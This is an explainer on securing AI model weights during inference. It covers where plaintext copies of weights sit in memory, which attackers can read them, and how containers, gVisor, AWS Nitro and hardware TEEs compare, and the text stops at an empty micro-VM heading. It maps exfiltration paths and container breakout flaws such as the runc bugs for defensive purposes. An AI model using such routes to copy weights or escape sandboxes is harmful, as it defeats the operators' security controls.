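# Software sandboxes and hardware-enforced isolation for protecting model weights

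## Where model weights are readable while a model runs

Model weights are the learned numbers of an AI model. Together with a short description of the model's architecture, a copy of them is enough to run the model on other machines, out of reach of the developer's monitoring and usage rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), put the number of parameters in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company; Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

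Developers can encrypt model weights in storage and on the network, but the model server (the program that loads the weights and answers requests) has to multiply the user's input by the actual numbers. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, this computation needs full access to the weights. Every running model therefore has at least one plaintext copy of its weights somewhere in a machine, and usually several. Isolation means keeping other software away from these copies. The host's software can provide it, for example through a sandbox that protects the machine from a program. The processor's hardware can also provide it, and can protect a program from the machine it runs on.

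### Levels of privilege

Software on a server runs at different privilege levels, which help determine which memory it can read. Ordinary programs have the fewest privileges. A running program is called a process, and a model server consists of one or more processes, often one per GPU (graphics processor). Whenever a process uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table that covers only the memory open to that process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, writes these tables and can point them at any memory in the machine, so it can read the memory of every ordinary process. Administrators can do much of the same through the kernel's debugging tools. To do anything outside its own memory, such as open a file or send work to a GPU, a process must make a request to the kernel, called a system call.

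A cloud server usually has another layer underneath, the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel, but the hypervisor allocates its memory and can read all of it. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, write that the host traditionally has "unlimited access to guest data", where the guest is the virtual machine. Firmware, the code built into the mainboard and the devices, sits below the hypervisor. It starts the machine, and part of it keeps running afterwards. The lowest layer is the hardware, which is exposed to anyone who can open the case and attach a probe.

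Each level can read what runs above it. A defence at the attacker's own level doesn't help much either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example that one kernel module could disable or bypass another that isolates a process. Only hardware can stop a lower level from reading what runs above it, as a trusted execution environment (TEE) does by blocking the host's own software from accessing part of a processor's work and memory.

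A container is a process, or a group of processes, to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network. Unlike a virtual machine, a container has no kernel of its own, so ten containers on a machine all make their system calls to the same kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can expose all ten. A program that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine gains control of only that virtual machine, unless the hypervisor also has a flaw. Cloud operators often run containers inside a virtual machine on a host, which is the physical machine together with the operating system and management software that run on it.

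### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a protection is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the protection, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it.

Suppose Alice and Bob have accounts on the same Linux server. Alice runs a model server, and only her account can read the weights file. Bob's programs cannot read the weights as long as the kernel checks file permissions correctly and keeps the two accounts' memory separate. The kernel's network card driver has nothing to do with the model, but it runs with the kernel's privileges, and a flaw in it could give Bob those privileges. The driver is therefore in the trusted computing base (TCB). The TCB also includes the GPU, its driver, the firmware, the processor, every program that runs as administrator,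 and Alice's model server, which could send the weights out. Bob's programs are outside the TCB because protecting the weights does not depend on them behaving well.

Now suppose Bob instead steals the disk, which Alice had encrypted. The TCB no longer includes the network driver, only the encryption software and whatever holds the key. The file and server are the same, but a very different set of components has to work, so a TCB only makes sense for a stated protection against a stated attacker.

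The Linux kernel's traditional threat model resembles Alice's first situation. As Reshetova and Bilbao describe it, the main attacker is an unprivileged program, the hardware is trusted, and the trusted computing base (TCB) includes all firmware and bootloaders (the programs that start the kernel).

### Following one terabyte of weights

Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, on a server with eight GPUs:

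$$10^{12} \text{ parameters} \times 1 \text{ byte} = 1 \text{ TB}, \qquad \frac{1 \text{ TB}}{8} = 125 \text{ GB per GPU}$$

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on current hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used a host with eight B200 GPUs, each with 183 GB of usable memory. Split evenly across them, the weights would take 125 GB per GPU and leave 58 GB, mainly for the stored intermediate results of ongoing conversations. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 250 GB per GPU and would not fit.

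The weight file is stored encrypted, on a local disk or in cloud storage, and a thief who copies it from there can't use it without the key. Where the plaintext first appears depends on which software decrypts the file. If the file system does, the kernel decrypts the file as it reads it and puts the plaintext in the page cache, the part of main memory where the kernel keeps file contents for reuse. If the model server fetches a key and decrypts the file itself, the page cache holds only ciphertext, and the plaintext first appears in the server's own memory. This keeps the plaintext from other processes that have permission to read the file, but not from the kernel, which can read both the page cache and the server's memory.

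*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) analyses the start-up of vLLM, a widely used open-source model server. By default, vLLM maps the weight files so that they appear as part of the process's own memory, then loads them into memory before copying them to the GPU. *UMLoad* (2026) describes much the same path for llama.cpp, another open-source program for running models. The mapped file enters the page cache, and the GPU transfer then reads from it directly or through staging buffers (temporary areas of main memory).

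Kabakibo and colleagues measured vLLM's speed, and in most of their runs the model files were still in main memory from an earlier run. To measure loading from disk, the researchers had to flush the cache on purpose. If the file system decrypts the files as it reads them, a plaintext copy can therefore remain in memory after the server that loaded it exits. How much of our one-terabyte model would remain depends on the machine's memory. One of their test machines had 2 TB, enough for the whole model. Another had 251 GB, so the kernel would have to discard early parts of the file to make room for later ones.

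From main memory, the weights cross PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPUs, in plaintext unless they have special protection. According to Asad and Grunseid, the hypervisor, the host operating system, another tenant of the machine, or a person with physical access could read them in host memory or on the link, given enough privilege. Tensorizer, a loader from the cloud company CoreWeave, places weights on the GPU without an intermediate copy in main memory, though they still cross PCIe. In tests by Kabakibo and colleagues, it took as little as 53–60% of the default loader's time.

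The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the model serves requests, because the GPU reads them again for every token (word fragment) it generates. The model server can read them there, as can the GPU's firmware and its driver, which runs in the kernel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that the GPU's debugging features, such as memory dumps, could bypass an otherwise sound boundary.

The eight GPUs usually hold different slices of the model. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a large serving system in which each parallel process loads only the part of the file it needs. An attacker who can read only one GPU then gets 125 GB of weights that don't make a working model. Reading main memory can yield more, since the page cache may hold the entire file.

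### The other copies

A minimal server would make only the copies above, but real ones make more because loading a large model takes time and operators don't want users to wait. In *HydraServe* (2025), a separate process prefetches weights from remote storage into shared memory, and the model server reads them from there once it has started, so two programs handle the plaintext. *DeepServe* describes a manager that predicts which models will need more capacity and loads them into the page cache in advance. It also describes copying weights directly from a running instance to a new one over the links between accelerators. WarmServe, a system covered in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), loads predicted models onto idle GPUs. *Tangram* (2025) proposes keeping the parameters of inactive models in GPU memory in case they are requested again. These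 techniques reduce waiting, but they also mean that weights can be readable on a machine before the first request and after the last one.

Deleting a copy of the weights may leave traces in memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, the kernel generally frees decrypted file contents in its caches without wiping them, so someone may recover parts of a file even after the key is gone. The kernel may also move a process's memory to a swap file on disk when space runs short, a crash may write it to a dump, and an operator who takes a snapshot of a running virtual machine saves the guest's memory too.

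The table lists the copies of the weights on a server without a TEE. "Kernel and below" includes the firmware and the hypervisor, if there is one. In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel can also read the guest's memory.

| Plaintext copy | How long it lasts | What can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Page cache, if the file system decrypts | Until the kernel reuses the memory, possibly after the server has stopped | Any process with permission to read the file; kernel and below |
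| Model server's memory and staging buffers | During loading, or longer if the server keeps them | The model server; administrators' debugging tools; kernel and below |
| Shared memory filled by a prefetcher | From before the server starts | The prefetcher and the model server; kernel and below |
| Data crossing PCIe | During the transfer | Software that controls the buffers at either end; a hardware probe |
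| GPU memory | The whole time the model serves, or longer if the system keeps idle models | The model server; GPU driver and firmware; kernel and below |
| Weights on standby GPUs or in transfer to a new instance | Before demand arrives, or during scaling | The processes on both sides; their drivers; kernel and below |
| Freed memory | Until something overwrites it | Kernel and below |
| Swap files, crash dumps, snapshots | Until someone deletes them | Anyone who can read those files, unless they are encrypted |

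### Why encryption does not cover the computation

Security engineers speak of data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (during computation). Encryption at rest protects against a stolen disk, and encryption in transit protects against someone listening on the network. Neither protects data while a program is using it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, storage encryption gives limited protection, if any, against attacks on a running system, and once someone has supplied the key, it is not designed to hide the plaintext from other users of that system. File permissions, which the kernel enforces, have to do that instead.

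Homomorphic encryption could in principle keep the weights encrypted while the model runs, because it allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Most work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs a long list of numbers into one ciphertext and supports addition, multiplication and rotation of the list. Other functions in the model must be approximated with polynomials. Each ciphertext can also go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping.

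In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) not mature enough for the scale and performance that AI inference requires. It has become a lot faster since. The usual test case is Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) processed an encrypted prompt in 43 seconds on several GPUs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds for a 128-token prompt on a single H100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for writing the answer.

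An ordinary server reads such a prompt in a small fraction of a second. A trillion-parameter model is also 125 times larger than the test case. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the fastest of these systems would need about 53 minutes to read a short prompt and up to three and a half hours to produce each token of the answer. This assumption is crude, and it overstates the time for models that use only part of their weights for each token. Memory is also a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues put the requirement for Llama-3-8B at 112 TB before compression, about 7,000 times the size of the weights at two bytes each. Their compression reduces this about a hundredfold.

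Even if these systems were much faster, they would not stop a thief on the server, because the user encrypts the prompt but the server holds the weights in plaintext. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the server's weights. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights confidential, but only from the client.

Some research covers encrypting the model as well. *FAME* (2025) describes a company that uploads an encrypted model to a cloud provider, which runs it on encrypted inputs. This requires multiplying two ciphertexts, which takes substantially more computation than the other basic operations, as *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains. The hundredfold compression in *Cerium* would probably be lost too, because it exploits regularities in how the system encodes plaintext weights, and good ciphertext has no such regularities.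 None of the times above apply when the model is encrypted.

For now, anyone who serves a large model has to leave its weights readable in the machine and control access to them by other means. The security of the weights therefore depends on who can reach those copies and which controls limit that access.

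## Deciding which attacker the isolation must stop

A software sandbox and a trusted execution environment (TEE) can run on the same server, and vendors describe both as isolation, but they stop different attackers. Anyone who wants to protect model weights needs a list of possible attackers and what each can do before the attack begins.

### Six attackers

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) divides attackers into four classes. (ANSSI is the French cybersecurity agency.)

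- A tenant is another customer with a virtual machine or a process on the same host. Tenants can use only their own resources, unless they find a flaw in the isolation or a side channel, which leaks information through timing, caches or access patterns instead of a direct read.
- A malicious administrator manages the host, for example as an employee of the cloud provider. This person can start workloads, change them before they start, and read or write their memory while they run. An intruder who has taken over the host has the same powers and belongs in the same class.
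- A physical attacker can get at the server itself, read the memory chips and tap the connections between components. The most skilled can extract secrets from the processor.
- The manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, can copy the private keys inside the processor. ANSSI also puts people here who have enough power to coerce a supplier.

ANSSI wrote for cloud customers in general, and its list omits two attackers who matter for a model server. One is the user, who sends requests and receives answers but has no account on the machine. The other is a compromised workload, meaning a model server that someone has taken control of through a flaw in its code or a malicious library. ANSSI warns that confidential computing does nothing to secure a vulnerable application inside the protected area, but it doesn't count the application as an attacker.

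Attackers can move from one class to another. A user whose request exploits a flaw in the model server now controls a workload. ANSSI points out that a tenant who escapes may gain an administrator's privileges. Suppose Bob rents a virtual machine on the host where Alice runs her model server. To steal her weights, he has to get out of his virtual machine and then read her server's memory from the host. A sandbox around Bob's programs can block his escape, and a TEE around Alice's server can block the read. A sandbox around Alice's server does very little against Bob, because it limits what her server can do to everyone else.

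The same server running the same software can also face quite different attackers depending on where it is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe developers who deploy models with cloud providers, with smaller providers close to the users, or on a customer's own premises. The administrators are the developer's employees in its own data centre, but the provider's employees in a rented cloud. On a customer's premises, the customer is the administrator and also has physical access to the server.

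The table shows whether each kind of isolation keeps the weights from each attacker. "Sandbox" includes ordinary virtual machines.

| Attacker | Software sandbox | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| User sending requests | No. The user gets answers through an interface that the server has to offer. | No. Requests and answers cross the boundary by design. |
| Another tenant | Yes, as long as the sandbox around the tenant's programs has no exploitable flaw. | Yes, as a second layer. A tenant who escapes to the host still can't read the protected memory directly, but side channels remain. |
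| Compromised workload | Partly. The sandbox protects the host and can close off network routes, but the workload already has the weights. | No. The attacker's code runs inside the boundary, where the weights are readable. |
| Administrator or intruder in control of the host | No. This person controls the software that enforces the sandbox. | Yes. This is its main purpose, though researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. |
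| Person with physical access | No. The weights are in plaintext in memory and on the links between components. | Partly. Memory encryption defeats simple reading, but vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise. |
| Manufacturer | No. The sandbox runs on the manufacturer's processor. | No. The manufacturer signs the firmware and controls the keys behind attestation. |

None of this keeps the service available. An administrator can always switch the machine off, which stops the model but doesn't reveal its weights.

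Physical access causes the most trouble in practice. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research institute RAND, defines five security levels, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The top two should withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for both levels, and asks for a TEE with protections against physical attacks. According to ANSSI, hardware vendors explicitly leave such attacks out of scope, so the operator has to protect against them by controlling access to the building. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation (a signed statement from the hardware about what is running) contains no information about who operates the machine. A genuine processor can produce the same kind of attestation after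 being stolen as it did in a guarded data centre, so a customer can't check remotely that the operator is controlling access.

The attacker also determines how much checking the customer must do. ANSSI considers ordinary virtual machines (VMs) adequate against other tenants and recommends confidential VMs as an additional layer. A customer who worries only about other tenants can check the system logs to confirm that the confidential mode is on. A customer who worries about an administrator can't rely on the logs, because the administrator could have forged them, and needs attestation instead.

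### Why better sandbox code does not stop an administrator

The table has a "no" for sandboxes against an administrator, and no improvement to the sandbox would change it. The argument goes like this:

1. To answer a request, the model server must have the weights in plaintext in its memory.
2. The host's software, meaning its kernel or hypervisor, enforces the sandbox.
3. Someone who controls that software can alter it, or can leave it as it is and read the memory from below.
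4. Fixing flaws in the sandbox makes it harder for a program to get out. It does not limit what the host's software can read.
5. To keep this person away from the weights, something outside their control has to enforce the boundary.

gVisor is a sandbox that handles a program's system calls in its own code so that the program doesn't deal with the host's kernel directly. Even if gVisor had no flaws and Bob, confined in it, couldn't escape, the administrator could still attach a debugger to Alice's server and copy its memory, which doesn't involve gVisor's code. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, its purpose is to add a defence against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs, and it relies on the host for protection against hardware attacks.

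Confidential computing enforces isolation with a mechanism outside the administrator's control. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group that promotes it, revised its definition in November 2022. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". "Data in use" excludes disk and network encryption, and "hardware-based" excludes a kernel module meant to hide one process from the others.

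The word "attested" is easier to overlook. Suppose Alice asks for a confidential VM, and a dishonest administrator gives her an ordinary one. Her software runs just as well, and the administrator reads the weights as soon as she loads them. Only attestation would have revealed the substitution. The consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) states that running a workload in a confidential VM without remote attestation does not meet the definition.

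A confidential VM's host counts as a possible attacker. ANSSI explains that a kernel written for a physical machine assumes its devices can be trusted. In a confidential VM, the host emulates many of those devices, so the guest has to treat their input as hostile. Developers have to harden the guest's kernel, drivers and firmware against attacks they could ignore in an ordinary virtual machine.

A TEE gives the host no new protection, though. The processor keeps the host's software out of the workload's memory, but a program inside the TEE can attack the host through the same calls and devices as before. Any protection the host has comes from the hypervisor, which confines a confidential VM as it would any other virtual machine. A TEE may even make attacks harder to detect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list disabled debugging features among the properties of a TEE, and without those features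 an honest administrator has fewer ways to notice that an attacker has taken over the program inside. A provider that runs strangers' code therefore still needs a sandbox, even if the code runs in a TEE.

### Micro-VMs also use the processor

Micro-VMs, small virtual machines with few emulated devices, don't fit neatly into the distinction made so far between software sandboxes and hardware TEEs. The processor runs the guest in a special mode and translates each of its memory addresses a second time, using tables that the guest can't see. If the guest tries to reach an address outside those tables, the processor blocks it, whatever code the guest runs. Confidential VMs build on the same features, and ANSSI describes them as using most of the existing virtualization infrastructure. Both kinds of virtual machine therefore seem to have hardware isolation, differing only in degree.

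In an ordinary virtual machine (VM), the processor restricts the guest but not the hypervisor. The hypervisor writes the page tables that the processor enforces, so it can give itself access to any page of the guest's memory. In a confidential VM, the processor also restricts the hypervisor, for example by encrypting the guest's memory with a key that no host software can obtain.

Encrypting a whole machine's memory with one key stops an attacker who reads the memory chips, but the hypervisor can still get plaintext because the processor decrypts memory for any software whose page tables point to it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, encrypts the memory of all its virtual machines (VMs) on recent processors, but only VMs with AMD SEV-SNP, a technology for confidential VMs, get their own key.

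gVisor's developers similarly warn against assuming that using virtualization hardware in itself makes a system more or less secure. gVisor can use the same hardware as a virtual machine to intercept system calls faster, but its developers think a virtual machine's safety depends largely on which parts of the host it can reach. Micro-VMs therefore show that "software against hardware" is a poor name for the difference. The third step of the argument still holds, because the administrator continues to control the tables.

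### AWS Nitro and operators without access

AWS Nitro is a more serious problem for the argument. It suggests that a provider might be able to use mostly its own software to build a host on which nobody has an administrator's powers to log in, alter the hypervisor or read memory. The third step would not apply to such a host, because it concerns people who have those powers.

Nitro combines custom hardware, firmware and a small hypervisor. AWS has used it for every virtual machine launched since early 2018 in EC2, its main cloud service. Separate cards handle storage, networking and machine management, and a security chip protects the firmware. According to AWS, no person or system has a mechanism to log in to these hosts or to read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer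 data. As a result, engineers can't debug a rare fault on the affected machine and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. Rama (2024) reports that AWS makes the same promise for AI model weights and for its GPU machines.

The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design at AWS's request. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, examined seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service. They found that the design fully supported all seven, and concluded that even a malicious Nitro developer could not slip unauthorised functions into the system.

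The review provides real evidence, but only about the design. The reviewers relied largely on interviews with Nitro's engineers and on AWS's documents. They did no hands-on testing and could not attest that the implementation matched what they had heard. The hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security were out of scope. AWS's later descriptions of the review are less careful. A slide in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) says that the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims" and leaves out these limits.

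Redford and Kuan added that their findings give no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chooses them or is forced to make them. This is the main weakness of Nitro as a counterexample. Its design takes the administrator's powers away from each employee, but the company still writes and signs the hypervisor and runs the service that installs it. If AWS's management decided to read a customer's memory, or a court ordered it to, AWS could develop, review and sign a hypervisor that does so without any internal control failing.

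AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated environments that a customer can split off from a virtual machine on AWS. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises enclave users to account for AWS as "a centralized point of trust", and a later post in the series states that the threat model for enclaves has to assume an honest hypervisor.

On a cloud that uses Intel or AMD processors, a provider who wants to read a confidential VM must find a flaw, physically attack the hardware or collude with the manufacturer. On Graviton machines, AWS designs both the processor and the hypervisor and owns the building, so it falls into three of ANSSI's four classes.

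Other sources disagree on how to classify Nitro. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list it among the hardware technologies for confidential computing, alongside those of Intel and AMD. They also present it as an example of "restricted operator access", and note that outsiders can find such restrictions hard to verify. AWS uses its own definition, which divides confidential computing into protection from the cloud operator and its software, and separation between a customer's more trusted and less trusted workloads. AWS offers Nitro itself for the first, and Nitro Enclaves for the second, to protect against the customer's own staff and applications.

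Wilson, an AWS vice president, lists four layers in his slides that keep operators out: hardware, software, a commitment in the service terms, and logging of all administrative commands. He also writes that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". The commitment in the service terms helps a customer who worries about a dishonest employee, because it gives AWS a legal reason to prevent the theft, but it helps less if the customer worries about AWS itself or its government.

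### A hypervisor with a proof

The Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program beneath the Nitro hypervisor, has given AWS a stronger answer to doubts about the code since June 2026. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, writes that the engine controls the second set of memory tables and that the rest of the hypervisor must go through it to make any change to them. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls it the only component that mediates access to customer data. An attacker who takes over the rest of the hypervisor would still have to get past the engine to reach that data.

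AWS's engineers formally verified the engine by writing a mathematical model of the code and proving theorems about it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Unlike tests, which cover particular cases, the proofs cover every case that the model allows. Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. They had grown to about 330,000 lines by the time Chong, Dockins and colleagues described the work at a 2026 conference.

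The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference. Imagine two copies of a machine, $s$ and $t$, identical except that Alice's virtual machine holds different weights in each. Write $s \sim t$ if an observer outside her virtual machine cannot tell the copies apart. In simplified form, the theorem states that this remains true after any operation the proof covers:

$$s \sim t \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{step}(s) \sim \mathrm{step}(t)$$

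The same result applies after every later operation, so no sequence of covered operations can reveal which weights Alice has. The full theorem exempts information that the design allows to leave the virtual machine, since otherwise her server could never send an answer. Under a separate integrity theorem, operations on one virtual machine cannot change the private state of another.

Earlier projects give some reason to expect this to work. Mulligan names the verified systems seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM as inspirations. The first proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, was about a quarter of a million lines long. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article by one of the engine's verifiers, seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts, though they still test the unverified parts and the assumptions they could not formalise.

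For now, the engine's proofs do little for a large model on rented GPUs. They cover the calls that create, run and shut down a virtual machine, along with some error handling, but Chong and colleagues list the management of PCI devices among the functions still to come. A GPU is a PCI device, and a large model's weights are in its memory nearly all the time. The engine also runs only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor, and those described in AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available* (2026) are for work such as application servers, caching and containers. The proofs also rest on assumptions, such as a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware.

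Even a complete proof would not refute the fifth step of the argument. The theorems cover one particular program, and a customer also needs to know that the host runs that program. On AWS, that assurance comes from AWS. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, an AWS-designed controller provides the hardware root of trust and manages the firmware of all the other parts. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Outsiders could then judge the program, but they would still depend on AWS to install it.

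A verified engine may well give stronger protection than any TEE against another tenant or an intruder who has broken into the upper part of the hypervisor, but it adds almost no protection against AWS itself.

### TEEs depend on firmware

The opposite objection is that TEEs are software too. A processor's protections depend partly on firmware written by engineers at Intel or AMD, and this firmware can have flaws like any other program. ANSSI counts it, including the processor's microcode, as part of the trusted computing base. On this view, "hardware-enforced" is mostly a label, because the customer has only switched from trusting one company's code to trusting another's.

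The reason to use a TEE is that it relies on the processor's firmware, instead of the host's kernel, to enforce isolation. An administrator can replace the kernel in an afternoon but can't sign new firmware, and the processor is supposed to accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer. Firmware can therefore meet the fifth step's requirement for an enforcer outside the administrator's control, as could any other software that the administrator can't change.

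As the objection shows, a confidential VM's protection against an administrator depends heavily on the signature check. According to ANSSI, keys have leaked through hardware attacks, and manufacturers have used weak cryptography. An administrator who can forge a signature controls the enforcer, and a confidential VM is then no better against them than an ordinary one until the manufacturer repairs the flaw. An administrator can also leave old firmware with a known flaw in place, so ANSSI advises customers to check the version number in the attestation report.

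The provider's code may also run inside the boundary. ANSSI found that cloud providers often supply the first program to run in a confidential VM, and that customers frequently can't inspect or replace it. Alice may have excluded the provider's hypervisor from her trusted computing base while still relying on the provider's firmware in the guest. The provider would then control a program that could read the weights, even if the hardware worked perfectly.

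### A difference of kind and of degree

The two kinds of isolation differ in who can change the mechanism that enforces them. Whoever administers the host can change it for a container or a micro-VM, AWS as a company can change it for Nitro, and the manufacturer can change it for a TEE on an Intel or AMD processor.

A simple model shows which part of the difference is one of kind. Let $p$ be the probability that a tenant escapes to the host, and $q$ the probability that someone in control of the host can get the weights out of the model server. Ignoring side channels and assuming that the two are independent:

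$$P(\text{tenant succeeds}) = p\,q, \qquad P(\text{administrator succeeds}) = q$$

Without a TEE, $q = 1$. If $p = 0.01$, a value invented for illustration, the tenant succeeds in 1% of attempts and the administrator in all of them. A perfect sandbox reduces the tenant's chance to zero and leaves the administrator's at 100%. Adding a TEE with $q = 0.1$ to the original sandbox reduces the tenant's chance to 0.1% and the administrator's to 10%. Improving the sandbox can't replace a TEE, because the administrator's chance of success doesn't depend on $p$.

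In practice, $q$ depends on the attacker's skill and budget. In its own threat model, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, the consortium aims only to "reduce the ability" of a platform's owner, operator or "pwner" (an intruder) to get at the data. ANSSI judges current TEEs not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. Against such an administrator, $q$ may be close to 1, in which case the difference in kind matters very little.

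An operator worried only about other tenants should put most of the effort into the sandbox or virtual machine around their programs, with a TEE as a useful extra. An operator worried about individual employees of the provider can choose a TEE or a design like Nitro. If the provider itself might be hostile, ANSSI advises switching to a trusted provider, or using dedicated hardware in a building with controlled access and adding confidential computing there.

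## Choosing a software sandbox: containers, gVisor and micro-VMs

How hard it is for Bob to escape a sandbox on Alice's host depends mostly on how much of the host's kernel his programs can use. Programs in a container call the host's kernel directly. gVisor intercepts these calls and handles them in a separate program. A micro-VM has its own kernel.

The kernel matters so much because it is large and has many flaws. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 Linux kernel entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, for the 24 months to May 2026. The five sandbox engines in their study had 11 between them. Many kernel entries concern drivers and features that a given server never uses, so 3,500 overstates the danger to any one host. Even so, a sandbox that keeps programs away from most of the kernel probably blocks access to far more flaws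 than it adds.

### Containers

Linux has no single feature called a container. Software such as Docker assembles one from several parts of the kernel:

- Namespaces give the container its separate view of the machine.
- Control groups limit how much processor time and memory it can use.
- Capabilities divide the administrator's powers into pieces, so that the root user inside the container can have only a few of them.
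- A seccomp filter tells the kernel which system calls to refuse.

Docker's default filter is generous. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, it allows 361 system calls unconditionally and refuses only a few dozen.

When Alice's model server reads its weights file from inside a container, the host's kernel handles the whole read. It checks each call against the filter, looks up the file's name in the container's file tree and checks the permissions. Then it copies the data from the page cache, or has the disk driver fetch the data first. An ordinary program's read takes the same path without the filter and with a different file tree, so a container runs at close to full speed. But the program inside the container can also reach a flaw anywhere along that path, and the filter can't block file reads because the server needs them.

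Setting up a container is also risky. Docker and many other tools do this with runc, a small program that usually runs with administrator rights. On 5 November, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three flaws in runc, each of which allowed a full breakout to the host. In all three, runc relied on a path that an attacker could redirect while the container was starting. It could then give the container write access to kernel settings it was supposed to protect, or write to them itself, and some of those settings affect the whole host. The maintainers had known such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences, but other researchers reported a working version before the broader fix was ready.

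Many administrators rely on AppArmor or SELinux, which restrict programs according to labels, as a second layer of defence. They helped little here, because one of the flaws let an attacker stop runc from applying the labels. User namespaces protected better against two of the flaws, because they turn the container's root user into an ordinary user on the host, who has no right to change the settings. Against the flaw that redirected runc's own writes, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself runs without the administrator's rights. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure.

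All three attacks required the attacker to control how a container starts, for example through a malicious image or build file. Alice could avoid them by running only images she trusts. A provider who lets Bob start containers from his own images can't do this, nor can a service that builds software from its users' files.

A product can also switch the protections off. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested Daytona, a product for running AI-generated code, and found that it started its runc containers in Docker's privileged mode. This disables both the seccomp filter and AppArmor, and an operator can't restore them without changing Daytona's source code. Someone judging an existing container setup therefore has to check its settings, because running in a container doesn't guarantee that these protections are on.

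### gVisor

The main part of gVisor is the Sentry, an ordinary process that does a kernel's work. Google wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. Here is what happens when Bob's program reads a file in gVisor:

1. The program asks to open the file. gVisor intercepts the system call before the host's kernel can carry it out, and passes it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry asks the Gofer, a separate process that manages the container's files. The Gofer opens the file on the host and gives the Sentry a handle to it.
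3. The program asks to read. The Sentry makes its own read call to the host's kernel, using that handle.
4. The host's kernel fetches the data from the page cache or the disk, and the Sentry passes it on to the program.

The host's kernel still reads the disk, but Bob's program never calls that kernel directly. Many kernel exploits depend on unusual arguments or an odd combination of calls, and Bob can't send these to the host because the Sentry composes every host call itself. gVisor's developers also expect the Sentry not to have the same flaws as the host's kernel, because its code is independent. In stricter configurations, the Gofer performs every file operation and the Sentry has no access to files. The directfs option instead lets the Sentry open files itself.

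If Bob takes over the Sentry through a flaw, he is still inside a confined process. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter on this process allows 84 system calls. These don't include opening files or creating sockets unless directfs or host networking is on. To escape, Bob would need a flaw in the host's kernel that he can exploit with the calls the filter allows.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked 14 kernel features that past exploits had used. A program in gVisor could reach five of them, while a program in Daytona's container could reach 11. Only one published gVisor flaw, from 2018, let a program escape to the host. Of gVisor's three CVE entries between May 2024 and May 2026, two were leaks of host information and one was a privilege escalation within the sandbox.

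The Sentry has to reimplement every kernel feature that a program uses, and gVisor's developers deliberately leave out specialised ones, so some programs don't run in it. Performance depends on how often a program makes system calls. In the heavier of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's two tests, which repeatedly loaded two Python data libraries, the Sentry made about 1.3 million host calls, compared with about 900,000 for the container. A model server reads its weights in large pieces, so loading them should be only slightly slower. The server's traffic with the GPU is harder to handle.

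### Micro-VMs

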